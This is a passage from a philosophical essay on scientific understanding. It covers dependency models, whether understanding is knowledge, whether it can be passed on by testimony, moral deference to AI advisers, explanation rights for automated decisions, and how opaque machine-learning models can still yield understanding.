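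A model is *inaccurate* if it gets some of these relations wrong, as when a gardener thinks that red pots make plants taller. It lacks *comprehensiveness* if it leaves some of them out, as when a gardener has never wondered about fertilizer. Sometimes we can improve a model in one respect only by making it worse in the other. We might include more factors but describe some of them wrongly, which is a kind of idealisation, or leave out factors we cannot describe correctly. Dellsén thinks that either change can increase understanding if the gain outweighs the loss.

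How good the model has to be depends on who is asking and why. A physician and an ecologist would expect different things from someone who said she understood human mating. Context also keeps trivial facts about independence from counting toward understanding. The 2016 US presidential election did not depend on the number of grains of sand on one of the Maldives, but knowing that doesn't help anyone understand the election.

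### Understanding without an explanation

Dellsén thinks that people can come to understand a phenomenon better without being able to explain it, because it can help to know what the phenomenon does not depend on. One of his examples is Galileo's argument against the idea that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. It can't do both, so the idea must be wrong. The argument does not show what the stones' acceleration *does* depend on, yet most philosophers who have discussed it agree that it gives us some understanding of how things fall.

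Peter Lipton thought it does so by showing that things had to be this way. Dellsén thinks the necessity is irrelevant, and gives the example of the apparent sizes of the sun and the moon. They look almost the same size from Earth because the sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away. For generations astronomers suspected some connection, but the match is a coincidence. It could easily have been otherwise, and we still understand it better once we know that it is a coincidence.

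Some facts may have no explanation. Physicists describe the strength of electromagnetic forces with the fine-structure constant, roughly 1/137. No accepted theory explains why it has that value, and physicists know it only from measurement. Suppose nothing explains it. A physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than a colleague still searching for an explanation, but she would not have explained anything.

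In other cases, we come to understand one thing through an explanation of another. Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom had electrons orbiting a nucleus but did not specify which orbits they could occupy. In Niels Bohr's later model, electrons could occupy only certain orbits, each with its own energy. An electron that jumps from one orbit to another gains or loses a fixed amount of energy, which explains why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. The model explains the light but not the orbits, which Bohr simply assumed. People nevertheless say that Bohr helped us understand the atom, and on Dellsén's account they are right, because he showed how the light depends on it.

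Kareem Khalifa, who thinks that understanding always involves explanation, disputes several of these cases. In one that Kvanvig proposed, an electron has an equal chance of going left or right, and it goes left. Kvanvig says we can understand this system even though nothing explains why the electron went left rather than right. Khalifa replies that the setup does explain this. By the standard he adopts, a fact is relevant to the explanation as long as it makes some difference to the probability of the electron going left. Dellsén answers by adding a second process. The electron goes through one of the two, and each gives it a 50 percent chance of going left. When we learn which one it went through, the probability stays at 50 percent, so by Khalifa's standard we have learned nothing relevant. But Dellsén thinks we surely understand what happened better than we did before.

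Khalifa and Dellsén also disagree about Galileo. Khalifa says that a person has minimal understanding of why p only if she believes that some q explains p, and her belief is at least approximately right. Galileo's argument only eliminates a wrong explanation, without supplying any q. Khalifa says this gives us "proto-understanding". Dellsén considers it a drawback of this view that we gain no understanding from the argument.

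This disagreement matters less than it may seem, because the two agree about what Galileo showed. Dellsén also accepts that understanding *why* something is so requires an explanation, and claims only that understanding a phenomenon does not. Still, his examples show that a what-if question can have a correct and informative answer even when the change it describes would make no difference. For example, the stone would have fallen just the same if it had been twice as heavy.

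### Are dependency models enough?

Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, argue that Dellsén's account fails to separate a scientist's understanding from a layperson's. They use a pair of equations that ecologists call the Lotka-Volterra model, which describes how the numbers of a predator and its prey change over time. With invented numbers for hares and lynxes, the equations might be:

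yearly change in hares = hares − 0.1 × hares × lynxes

yearly change in lynxes = 0.05 × hares × lynxes − 0.5 × lynxes

Hares breed, and lynxes eat them. Lynxes die at a steady rate, and increase by eating hares. If there are 20 hares and 5 lynxes, hares are increasing by 10 a year and lynxes by 2.5 a year. By the time there are 15 lynxes and still 20 hares, hares are decreasing by 10 a year while lynxes continue to increase. Once only 5 hares are left, the lynxes are decreasing as well. When there are few enough lynxes, the hares recover and the cycle starts again.

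Suppose a person knows only that the growth of each population depends on its own natural birth or death rate and on how many hares the lynxes eat. Her dependency model includes every factor in the equations, and all its arrows are correct, so by Linnemann and Michels' standards it is as accurate and comprehensive as it could be. But she doesn't know that the populations rise and fall in cycles, and she can't tell whether 15 lynxes are enough to make the hares decline.

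To close this gap, Linnemann and Michels also judge a dependency model by how close it comes to the established scientific models of the same subject. This separates the ecologist from the layperson, but it gives little guidance where there is no established model. They also discuss a simpler requirement, that a dependency model should represent how much one thing changes with another, as Woodward's formulas do, and not just whether it changes. This requirement could close much of the gap.

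Linnemann and Michels also complain that Dellsén ignores whether a person is aware of a model's limits. Suppose you model a basketball as a single point that does not spin. This works well enough for choosing the angle of a shot but is useless for advice about spin. Or suppose you estimate the fish population of a lake from what you catch in a net. The smallest fish slip through the mesh, so you can't learn anything about them from your catch. They think that a scientist has to know about such limits in order to understand, and that a dependency model can't include them.

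Dellsén has a fair reply to the basketball example. Someone who knows that the model fails for spinning balls knows that a ball's path depends on its spin, and a dependency model is supposed to include that kind of fact. The fish example is harder for him to answer. The size of the mesh doesn't affect how many fish are in the lake, only what you can conclude about them. So a person could have a good model of the lake without knowing how far to trust it.

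This leaves open what it is to *grasp* a model. Dellsén uses the word for whatever relation holds between a person's mind and the model, and he allows that the person might represent the model through a set of propositions that describe it. But then it is not clear why someone who had memorised all the propositions, like the reader of the book about Tibbles, would fail to grasp the model. Linnemann and Michels are also neutral about grasping, so their additions improve the model but don't explain what someone who has only memorised it lacks. To explain that, Dellsén would need something like Hills's abilities.

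### Is understanding just more knowledge?

Several philosophers think that ordinary knowledge can account for all of this. Khalifa calls his version the "explanatory model of understanding", or EMU. In *EMU Defended*, he claims that theories of how we know scientific explanations already capture every philosophically relevant idea about scientific understanding. Paulina Sliwa takes a similar view of the house fire. Sullivan reports that, for Sliwa, a child who knows the cause of the fire understands why it happened, though only a little, and the parent understands better because the parent knows more about why it happened. Amber Riaz describes full understanding as "hyper-knowledge", which includes knowing why p, why various similar things are so, and why the differences between the cases matter.

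Lewis Carroll's Tortoise raises a problem for this view. Imagine giving the gardener who memorised the formula a list of how tall the plant would have grown with 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 litres of water. He now knows the answers to several what-if questions, but he can't tell us what would have happened with 3.5 litres. We could add that amount to the list, and as many others as we like, and he still wouldn't be able to work out an answer for himself. Sliwa can say that the gardener still lacks knowledge of *how* to work out the answers. But philosophers have long disagreed about whether knowing how to do something is just knowing facts.

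Sullivan tries to show that we need not settle that question. She starts from *virtue epistemology*, a family of theories on which a person knows something when she gets it right through her own competence and not by luck. If Mel sees that a traffic light is red, he knows it is red, because he would also have been right if it had been another colour, whereas Jane doesn't know if she just makes a lucky guess. Mel's knowledge depends on an ability, but what he knows is a plain fact. Sullivan contrasts this with the ability to centre a lump of clay on a potter's wheel, which nobody can acquire just by watching videos, because they have to learn by touch what the clay feels like.

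Sullivan then argues that Hills's abilities are all more like Mel's than like the potter's. In her version of the fire, sparks from old 9-volt batteries set a cardboard box alight, and the owner tells his daughter that batteries caused the fire. To follow the explanation, the daughter needs to understand sentences, as she does whenever she learns from another person. To explain it in her own words, she has to answer a question, which anyone who knows a fact can do. Drawing a conclusion from a reason is like judging which sources to trust, as a good detective does. Handling similar cases is part of any competence, since none works in only one exact situation. Sullivan thinks that a person who can conclude that the 9-volt batteries started the fire could also conclude that AA batteries would not have.

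Xingming Hu reaches a similar result by asking how much a person must be able to do to know a cause. In his argument, as Morita presents it, a child pushes a toy car and says that it is moving because she pushed it, but she cannot say what would have happened if she had not. Hu thinks that she does not even *know* that her push is making the car move. To know this, she would also have to rule out some other possible causes, such as her having named her dog Mia. If she can do that, she can say that the car would have moved whatever she had called the dog. So anyone who knows a cause can answer some what-if questions, though Hu does not claim that such a person has a sophisticated understanding.

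Morita replies that Sullivan and Hu have confused the abilities that people need *before* they can know something with the abilities that they gain when they understand it. Suppose Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that ammonia molecules are *polar*, which means that one end has a slight negative charge and the other a slight positive charge, and that this is because they are shaped like a pyramid. She has good reason to trust the book, since her teacher recommended it. So she knows why ammonia is polar, and she knows it through an ability of her own. But that is an ability to choose textbooks. She may have no idea what follows from the fact that water molecules are bent, or whether ammonia would still be polar if its molecules were flat triangles with the nitrogen atom in the middle. (It would not be, because the pulls on the charges would cancel out.)

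This seems a good answer to Sullivan. People who are excellent judges of sources can be very bad at chemistry, and the daughter who trusts her father about the batteries may be unable to tell whether AA batteries are any safer. But it does not refute everything Sullivan says. Her main conclusion is that understanding why is unlike the potter's skill, and she leaves open that grasping might differ from believing in some other way.

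Morita argues, against Hu, that the child can answer the easy questions because she already has the concept of a cause. He notes that he can answer some what-if questions about events whose causes he does not know. For example, he can say that a car crash near the station would still have happened if his cat had not been sitting on his keyboard. Other questions need more than the concept of a cause. Suppose Bob has learned that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn counterclockwise because of the direction in which the earth rotates. He can probably work out what would happen if the earth rotated the other way, but he may not be able to say which way water will turn as it drains from his bath. The force produced by the earth's rotation matters only on a very large scale, so he can't infer the answer from typhoons. If Bob does not realise this, Morita thinks that Bob knows why typhoons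 turn as they do but doesn't understand it.

If Morita is right, Grimm's minimum is too low to be much use as a test. The boy who sees that there would have been no fire if the wires had been sound may be showing only that he knows what "because" means. But Morita admits that he cannot say exactly how deep a question has to be, and he agrees with Hu that "know" and "understand" are often interchangeable at a low level. Bob's bath is a demanding test that a good many people who understand typhoons fairly well would probably fail.

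Morita's argument also does little to weaken Sliwa's position. Sliwa could say that anyone who answers the question about flat ammonia knows something that Alice doesn't. Morita would reply that two students can read the same textbook with the same background knowledge, yet only one may be able to work out the answer. That student must have some ability that the other lacks, though Morita leaves open what it is. The dispute then seems to be about whether to count the ability to work out new answers as part of knowledge. Either way, a teacher who wanted to find out whether Alice understood would have to ask her a question that the book doesn't answer.

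The accounts differ on how much more the teacher should ask. The table shows how each applies to someone who says she understands why the potted plant is 32 centimetres tall.

| Account | What she must have | What would show that she understands |
|---|---|---|
| Grimm | A view of how changes in the cause would change the effect | She says correctly that less water would have meant a shorter plant. Each further what-if question she can answer shows more understanding. |
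| Hills | Six abilities to follow, give and extend the explanation | She explains the height in her own words, predicts the height of a plant with different treatment, and finds the reason why another plant is stunted. |
| Dellsén | An accurate and comprehensive model of what plant growth depends on | She says what affects growth and what does not, such as the colour of the pot, with few mistakes or gaps. |
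| Linnemann and Michels | A dependency model close to the established science, and awareness of its limits | She says how much each factor matters and where the formula breaks down, for example at 500 litres of water. |
| Khalifa and Sliwa | Knowledge of the explanation | She knows the correct explanation. The more she knows about why the plant grew as it did, the better she understands. |
| Hu | Knowledge of the cause, for simple understanding | She says that the plant would have been shorter without the water, and rules out causes that made no difference. |
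| Morita | Abilities beyond those she needed to learn the cause | She answers a question that her source did not cover and that she could not answer just by knowing what a cause is. |

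## Whether understanding can be passed on or borrowed

The teacher who asks Alice about flat ammonia presumably understands why real ammonia is polar. She can pass on what she knows more or less by telling Alice, but many philosophers think she can't pass on her understanding that way. If they are right, an AI system could explain its conclusions perfectly and people would still only have more statements to believe.

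### The argument against passing it on

Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, noted that every schoolboy knows the difference between accepting that some lines prove a theorem and seeing how they prove it. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, traces the modern debate to Burnyeat and other readers of Plato. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When a speaker passes something on by testimony, the hearer gets it by accepting what the speaker says.
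2. To understand why p, a person has to grasp how p depends on its reason.
3. Nobody gets this grasp just by accepting what a speaker says.
4. So nobody can pass on understanding why p by testimony.

The argument does not apply to knowing why, since the hearer can get that just by believing a good source.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Alison Hills defends it by saying that a grasp consists of abilities, which come from practice. Hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bike from a textbook. Linda Zagzebski thinks that hearers have to reach understanding through their own thinking, and that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand.

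Lynch gives a fuller defence in *Understanding and Coming to Understand*. He distinguishes the state of understanding from the act of coming to understand, and argues that understanding "can't be outsourced" because nobody can be in the state without having performed the act. He thinks the act is creative because it gives a person ideas that are useful and new to her, even if everyone else has had them already. She gets them by putting things together in her imagination, and they surprise her. According to a story that is probably false, Descartes invented his coordinates after watching a fly and realising that he could fix its position by its distances from the walls and ceiling. Lynch thinks a child who sees for the first time why 0.150 is smaller than 0.5 is doing the same sort of thing. An art teacher can show me how to paint and suggest subjects, but I create something only when I go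 beyond copying her. In the same way, he argues, you can give me a theorem, but I have to draw the connections that show me why it is true.

Grimm compares passing on a fact and passing on understanding to two ways of giving someone a corkscrew. If I hand it to you whole, you can use it right away. If I hand it to you in pieces, you have to assemble it before you can open any wine, and you might not manage it. According to the argument, a speaker can pass on a fact whole but can pass on understanding only in pieces that the listener has to put together.

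### What a prepared hearer can learn

Grimm thinks this contrast comes from a poor choice of examples. Philosophers usually discuss how to explain things like quantum mechanics and internal combustion engines, but most explanations are much simpler. While waiting at Paddington station, he heard over the intercom that the train to King's Cross was late because a passenger had fallen ill. Grimm says that he and everyone else on the platform then understood why the train was late. Someone who asks why a dish is so spicy, and hears that the cook put jalapeños in it, also understands at once.

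Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, offers an explanation of why these cases are so easy. Suppose you are watching baseball and the pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls, which lets the batter walk to first base. A fan tells you that this batter is very good and the next one is poor. If you have hardly seen a game, you still have to work out how giving away a base could help the pitcher's team. But if you know baseball well and just didn't know these two players, you understand as soon as you hear this. Boyd says that you "slot in" the new fact among relationships you already grasp. You still have to do the grasping yourself, but it takes no more effort than listening. An experienced boxer who has fought only right-handers may likewise need just one sentence to understand how to beat a left-hander, while a beginner would need a lot of sparring.

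Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, reaches a similar view without treating understanding as an ability. She pictures everything a person accepts as a web, and thinks the person understands a fact when it fits into that web. A fact can fail to fit because the person could not have derived it from the rest, because it contradicts something else they believe, or because it is not connected to anything. I can add a fact to my web on your authority even if it does not fit, which would explain why knowledge is easier to pass on than understanding. It would also explain why the fire chief's sentence helps an electrician more than the boy. The electrician can connect "faulty wiring" to what he already believes about current and heat, while for the boy it is an isolated fact that he can't do much with.

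Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, disputes the argument itself. He agrees that understanding gives people abilities, but he thinks these are a result of understanding, not part of it. For example, you can predict what a climate policy would do *because* you understand why the climate is warming. Anyone who learns a fact can also draw obvious conclusions from it, and nobody infers from this that facts can't be passed on. Hazlett also doubts that every ability needs practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to test whether meat is done by comparing it with the muscle below their thumb. The muscle feels like rare meat when the thumb touches the index finger, and it gets firmer as you add the other fingers. Most people who hear this can do it on the first try.

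Learning facts from other people isn't always easy either. The hearer needs the right concepts and has to work out what the speaker means and whether to trust her. So Hazlett thinks it is hard to find a kind of mental work that understanding always requires and knowledge by testimony never does. He also objects that philosophers rely on intuition to say that the boy doesn't understand why the house burned down, but on a theory to say that he *knows* why. The boy could just as naturally say, "I know it was the wiring, but I don't really know why the house burned down."

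These replies seem to refute the claim that nobody can pass on understanding by telling. The passengers at Paddington could answer some what-if questions about their train. They could say, for instance, that it would probably have been on time if nobody had fallen ill, and that a different advertisement on the platform would have made no difference. But they knew how a sick passenger can hold up a train before they heard the announcement. Boyd himself accepts that an expert talking to a novice may only be able to lay the groundwork for understanding. Greco thinks every account of understanding has trouble explaining how even a longer course of teaching, such as a series of history lectures, can pass it on. Part of the answer may be that a student in such a course also has time to think, ask questions and make mistakes, so some of her understanding may not come from the lecturer's words.

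There may at first be no one prepared to understand an explanation of a superhuman conclusion. Boyd uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something a mathematics professor can easily understand, but he means understanding what the hypothesis says, which is different from understanding why it is true. If the proof relies on ideas that professors already have, a good explanation might let them understand the rest, but if it relies on new ideas, they will have to learn those first, as students do.

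Another question is whether an AI system can pass on understanding if it has none itself. Boyd assumes for the sake of argument that a speaker must have whatever she passes on. But he notes that, according to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, hearers learn from a speaker's words, not her state of mind. If Lackey is right, a good explanation could help a prepared reader even if the system that wrote it understands nothing.

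### Having the answers on demand

Perhaps people do not need the system to pass understanding on to them. Suppose they just keep the system at hand, and it correctly answers every what-if question they ask. Do they now understand, or do they and the system understand together?

A lookup table is a simpler case to start with than an AI system. Suppose somebody replaces the gardener's list of five plant heights with a table that gives the correct height for every combination of water, fertilizer and anything else that affects plants. The gardener can then answer any question about the plant's height by finding the right row.

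He still seems to be missing something. With ten factors that can each take ten values, the table has 10 billion rows, and reading it at one row per second would take more than 300 years. Someone who understands the plant formula can see immediately that an extra litre of water adds 2 centimetres, however much fertilizer the plant got. The table contains the same pattern, but the gardener will find it only if he thinks to compare the right rows. Otherwise, he takes each row on trust as a separate fact.

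In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar case, in which a machine holds a conversation by searching a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but Block thought the only intelligence in them would be that of its programmers. Unlike the machine, the gardener has a mind and understands plenty of other things. But when he reads out the right height, the credit still seems to belong to whoever made the table.

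The accounts of understanding support this verdict only with some interpretation. The gardener easily passes Grimm's test, since he can answer every what-if question. Hills's list of abilities supports the verdict better, because the gardener may be unable to explain the height in his own words. But he could use the table to predict how other plants will grow, or to look for the reason one is stunted. Hills would presumably say he must be able to do these things without the table. The table might count as an excellent dependency model, but Dellsén would still require the gardener to grasp it.

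Some philosophers doubt that there is a sharp line between what a person can do and what her tools do for her. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as someone with a good memory would have. The notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for other people, since he always has it with him, can find things in it easily, and trusts it without question.

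If they are right about Otto, someone who always carries an AI system might be said to have its answers in mind in the same sense. But Otto wrote his notebook himself and accepted each entry as he wrote it, whereas the system's user has never seen most of its answers. The notebook also gives Otto only an address. He works out for himself that he should go there if he wants to see the exhibition, and that there is no point in going if the museum is closed. The AI system supplies the address and does this reasoning too. So even if a person's beliefs can extend into a notebook, it does not follow that her understanding extends into a system that reasons for her.

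The idea that the *pair* understands is more plausible in some cases than in others. Two scientists may write a paper that neither could have written alone, because one knows the biology and the other the statistics. Each can tell whether the other's contribution makes sense, and if either left, the project would be stuck. It seems reasonable to say that they understand their result together. But if the gardener left, the system would answer questions about the plant just as well. If anything in this partnership understands the plant, it is the system, and the gardener only has access to the system.

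### Knowing what to ask

The gardener also has to choose his questions. Suppose the boy outside his burned house has a system that correctly answers any question about the fire. He might ask whether the house would still have burned down if he had left his night light off, if he had been good that week, or if the family had taken the dog with them. The answer to each is yes. He could keep asking questions like these, and get only true answers, without ever asking about the fuse.

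Lynch thinks knowing which questions to ask is part of understanding. Socrates said he knew very little, but he was extremely good at asking questions. A good mechanic can work out what to check next when a repair fails, and a good doctor what a drug might do before she gives it to anyone. Knowing what to ask depends on what people already understand, so those who most need an AI system's help will often be the worst at getting it.

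An AI system could tell the boy, without being asked, that the fuse matters more than the dog. But then it is explaining the fire to him, and how much he gets out of the explanation depends, as it does for any hearer, on how well prepared he is.

Someone who does know what to ask can use the system to gain understanding of her own. Suppose a second gardener suspects that water and fertilizer matter but doesn't know the formula. She asks how tall the plant would have grown with 1 litre of water and 1 gram of fertilizer, and the system answers 15 centimetres. With 2 litres and 1 gram it would have been 17, and with 1 litre and 2 grams it would have been 18. So a litre of water seems to add 2 centimetres and a gram of fertilizer 3. She predicts that the plant would have grown to 20 with 2 of each, and the system gives the same answer. After a few more checks, she no longer needs the system for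 questions of this kind. She has used it as a scientist uses an experiment, but without having to wait for plants to grow.

This works because the formula is short. If the answers followed no pattern that a person could hold in her head, she would have to go back to the system every time.

People may not notice the difference between understanding something and having access to someone who does. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016). They described unfamiliar natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows without any source of light, and told some people that scientists fully understood the phenomenon and others that scientists could not yet explain it. Nobody received the explanation, but people rated *their own* understanding higher when they thought that scientists understood. In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when scientists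 had an explanation but it was secret, so it seems to depend on people thinking they could get the explanation.

The experimenters had told the participants nothing about why the rock glowed, so the participants could not have known what would have stopped it from glowing. They may have meant only that they could look the explanation up, which is a real advantage over nobody knowing it. But Sloman and Rabb conclude that people fail to separate what they know from what others know. If so, an always-available AI system might make people feel that they understand many things they have never asked it about.

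### Taking a moral decision on someone's word

It probably doesn't matter much whether the gardener understands his plant, so long as it grows. Understanding may matter more in decisions about how to treat others. Hills describes a woman, Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises some moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend who is usually reliable, and believes her when she says that eating meat is wrong.

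Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that nobody would object if Eleanor had only asked her friend whether animals can suffer, or if she had asked for advice about the moral question and then assessed it critically. People are uneasy about what Hills calls *pure* moral testimony, in which the friend gives a moral verdict without reasons and Eleanor simply trusts her.

One explanation of this unease is that Eleanor does the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose again that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer. Eleanor turns down a steak because of what her friend said, and she need not think about the animals at all. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd explains that critics of deference often put this in terms of *moral worth*, roughly the credit a person deserves for doing what is right. In an example he takes from Paulina Sliwa, Sam sees a child drowning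 in a lake but hesitates because he would ruin his expensive new suit. He phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child. If Sam then jumps in, he does what he should, but most of us would not think well of him.

*In Defense of Moral Testimony* (Sliwa 2012) nevertheless defends relying on such testimony. Sam's case is a weak argument against it, since the problem seems to be that he needed to ask. People usually ask for moral advice about harder questions. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) describes Anna, a journalist who is about to travel to a dangerous area. If she tells her parents where she is going, they will lose sleep worrying, and if she doesn't, she will have to lie to them. Anna thinks carefully and decides to lie, which we are to suppose is a mistake. Dishaw says that she still partly understands her situation, because she sees that her parents'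 worry is a reason not to tell them and that having to lie is a reason to tell them.

Now suppose that Anna had asked a wiser friend and taken her advice to tell the truth. Anna would have seen the same reasons and given them some weight, relying on her friend only to say which was stronger. She would be hard to fault. So a person can sometimes defer to someone else about what to do and still act for the right reasons.

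The defenders can also ask what Eleanor should have done instead. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives her knowledge at best, and that understanding would be better. But ignoring her friend would not give her understanding either. She would just know less, and would probably go on eating meat. She can also stop eating meat on her friend's word and keep thinking about the question.

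The case for deference is even stronger when the mistakes harm other people. Suppose an official decides 1,000 disability benefit claims a year. He gets 100 wrong using his own judgement, but would get only 20 wrong if he always followed an AI system. If he insists on acting only on reasons he understands, 80 more people a year will get the wrong decision. They could fairly complain that he cares more about his own moral worth than about them. Wanting to treat as many claimants as possible correctly seems to be a good reason to follow the system.

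But the official then has the same reason to give everyone, that the system makes fewer mistakes than he does. This is as true for the 20 people the system gets wrong as for the other 980, so it can't help any of the 20 show that their case is an exception, or help the official notice them. To spot the errors, he would need to know something about what the system's decisions depend on and what they ought to depend on.

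### Advisers that give reasons

An AI adviser can offer more than pure testimony. Eleanor could ask it *why* eating meat is wrong, and then ask about fish or hens that live outdoors. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, note that people are much less uneasy when someone takes it on trust that an action is wrong *because it is unjust* than when someone takes it on trust only that it is wrong. If Eleanor learns that the reason is the animals' suffering, she can at least refuse the steak for their sake. And if she thinks about the answers, she may come to see for herself what the wrongness depends on.

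People seem quite willing to take this sort of advice from AI systems. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* advice column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study measured only how good the advice *seemed* to readers, who may well prefer advice that is fluent or agrees with them. It suggests that many people would consult an AI adviser about a question like Eleanor's, but it doesn't show whether they would assess the adviser's reasons or just follow its advice.

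Understanding the reasons may not be enough, either. Dishaw imagines a hedge fund manager who wants to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price. The manager can explain very well why this would be wrong. He knows that he couldn't justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. But he doesn't see why that should stop him, and he goes ahead. Dishaw rejects the objection that the manager understands perfectly and merely has bad motives, because a weak-willed manager would at least conclude that he ought not to raise the price, even if he then gave in to temptation, and this one never does. Dishaw therefore thinks that moral understanding includes seeing how a fact bears on what to do, as well as why it is true. If so, someone could follow every explanation an AI adviser gave her, answer every what-if question about it, and still lack part of what she needs to act well.

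### Answering to the people affected

Anyone who makes official decisions has to answer for them. Hazlett argues that when you accept something on another person's word, you may refer challengers to that person for the evidence, and you may blame her if she is wrong. He sets moral cases aside, and for ordinary facts this works well. If I tell you, on a historian's word, that Grant was sober at the battle of Shiloh, you can ask the historian for the evidence.

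It works less well for someone who has just lost her benefits. If the official refers her to an AI system, the system may give her reasons, but it cannot take responsibility for the decision or make amends. She may also feel that the official owes her an explanation because he turned her down. He could answer for relying on the system, and his agency could answer for buying it, but neither answer would tell her why she lost her benefits.

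An Austrian phone company refused to give a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how the assessment had actually used her data. The court said that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough, but suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result.

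This is very close to Woodward's idea of an explanation. The customer can use it to check whether the data were right and perhaps to change what the result depended on. But suppose she learns that she would have got the contract if she had lived at a different address. She now knows something about why the company refused her, and she may well ask why her address should count against her. A what-if answer about the assessment can't settle that. Someone at the company would have to explain what an address has to do with whether a person pays her phone bill.

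## Explaining an AI system and explaining what it found

The Austrian customer could ask why the system had rated her so low. She could also ask why someone like her would be less likely to pay a phone bill, if that is even true. The second question is about people rather than the system. Research on "explainable AI" tends to conflate the two, because an explanation of why a system output p can look a lot like an explanation of why p is true.

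### What a retina can tell

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a *neural network* to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, in this case drawn from 175,825 photographs. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network was right 86.5 percent of the time, and 78.6 percent of the time on photographs from another source. Its output depended a good deal on the fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives the sharpest vision.

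Suppose the network outputs "male" for Tom's photograph, and Tom is male. The network gives that output partly because of how his fovea looks, but Tom is male because he inherited a Y chromosome from his father. A biologist could explain this without having heard of the network. So someone can know why the network output "male" without knowing why Tom is male, and the other way round.

The two explanations answer different what-if questions. If we changed how the fovea looks in the photograph, the network might output "female", but Tom would still be male. His retina is a sign of his sex, as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm.

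An eye researcher would probably be more interested in why men's and women's retinas differ at all, which she can't learn from either explanation. The network gives her good evidence that they differ, and the fovea is a sensible place to start looking. Other researchers have tried to find features that people could use to tell the photographs apart. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) discusses this search. But she would still have to find out how a person's sex affects the retina.

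### Sullivan on opacity

Nobody can say what most of the weights in a large network do. Philosophers call this *opacity*. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity as such doesn't prevent us from understanding the world through a model, although many have assumed that it does.

She starts with a much simpler model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether cities could become segregated solely because of people's preferences about their neighbours. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours were of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours moves if two of them are like it, but stays if three are. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule lets every coin stay where it is in the minority.

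To learn from this model, we don't need to know which coin went where, or whether Schelling used a computer or a real board. Similarly, a climate scientist whose program multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to 7 doesn't need to know whether it starts at 1 or at 7. But we do need to know whether real people move house for the reason represented in the model. Without evidence that they do, Schelling had only a *how-possibly explanation*, which describes something that could cause segregation. Sullivan says that if all real segregation had resulted from racism, his model would have explained none of it. Many years passed before anyone tested the model against real cities, and the tests gave it limited support.

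Sullivan's name for a lack of such evidence is *link uncertainty*. She applies the idea to three neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

The first, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained it on data from more than 700,000 patients, and it predicted many conditions, including schizophrenia, more accurately than rival models. Joel Dudley, one of the researchers, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence that a patient is ill. This suggests that for other diseases the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Link uncertainty is therefore high, since the prediction might have changed if a doctor had not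 ordered a test, even though the patient would have been just as ill.

It is much lower for a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles, because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. The network was trained mostly on photographs of white skin, so it is unreliable for other patients. Within that limit, Sullivan thinks it can help a doctor explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The doctor might say, for example, that there would have been less reason for a biopsy if the mole had had an even border. This is a fairly modest explanation, since an uneven border does not cause cancer.

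The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified them correctly 91 percent of the time, and for women it did so 83 percent of the time. Its makers took this to support a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. Sullivan thinks link uncertainty is so high in this case that the network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

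The evidence that would reduce link uncertainty depends on the field. For Deep Patient, Sullivan suggests building other statistical models to check for the same patterns, following patients over many years, and running clinical trials. Suppose the network linked a common drug to later kidney disease. A trial that assigned the drug at random would be an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it would let doctors say what would have happened to a patient without the drug. Sullivan (2022) later replied to critics in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, saying that the network only suggests an explanation of the disease, which scientists have to support with evidence from elsewhere.

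She accepts that we could explain very little with a model if we knew nothing about it except its inputs and outputs. But she thinks we usually know more, including how its makers trained and tested it and roughly which features matter to its output.

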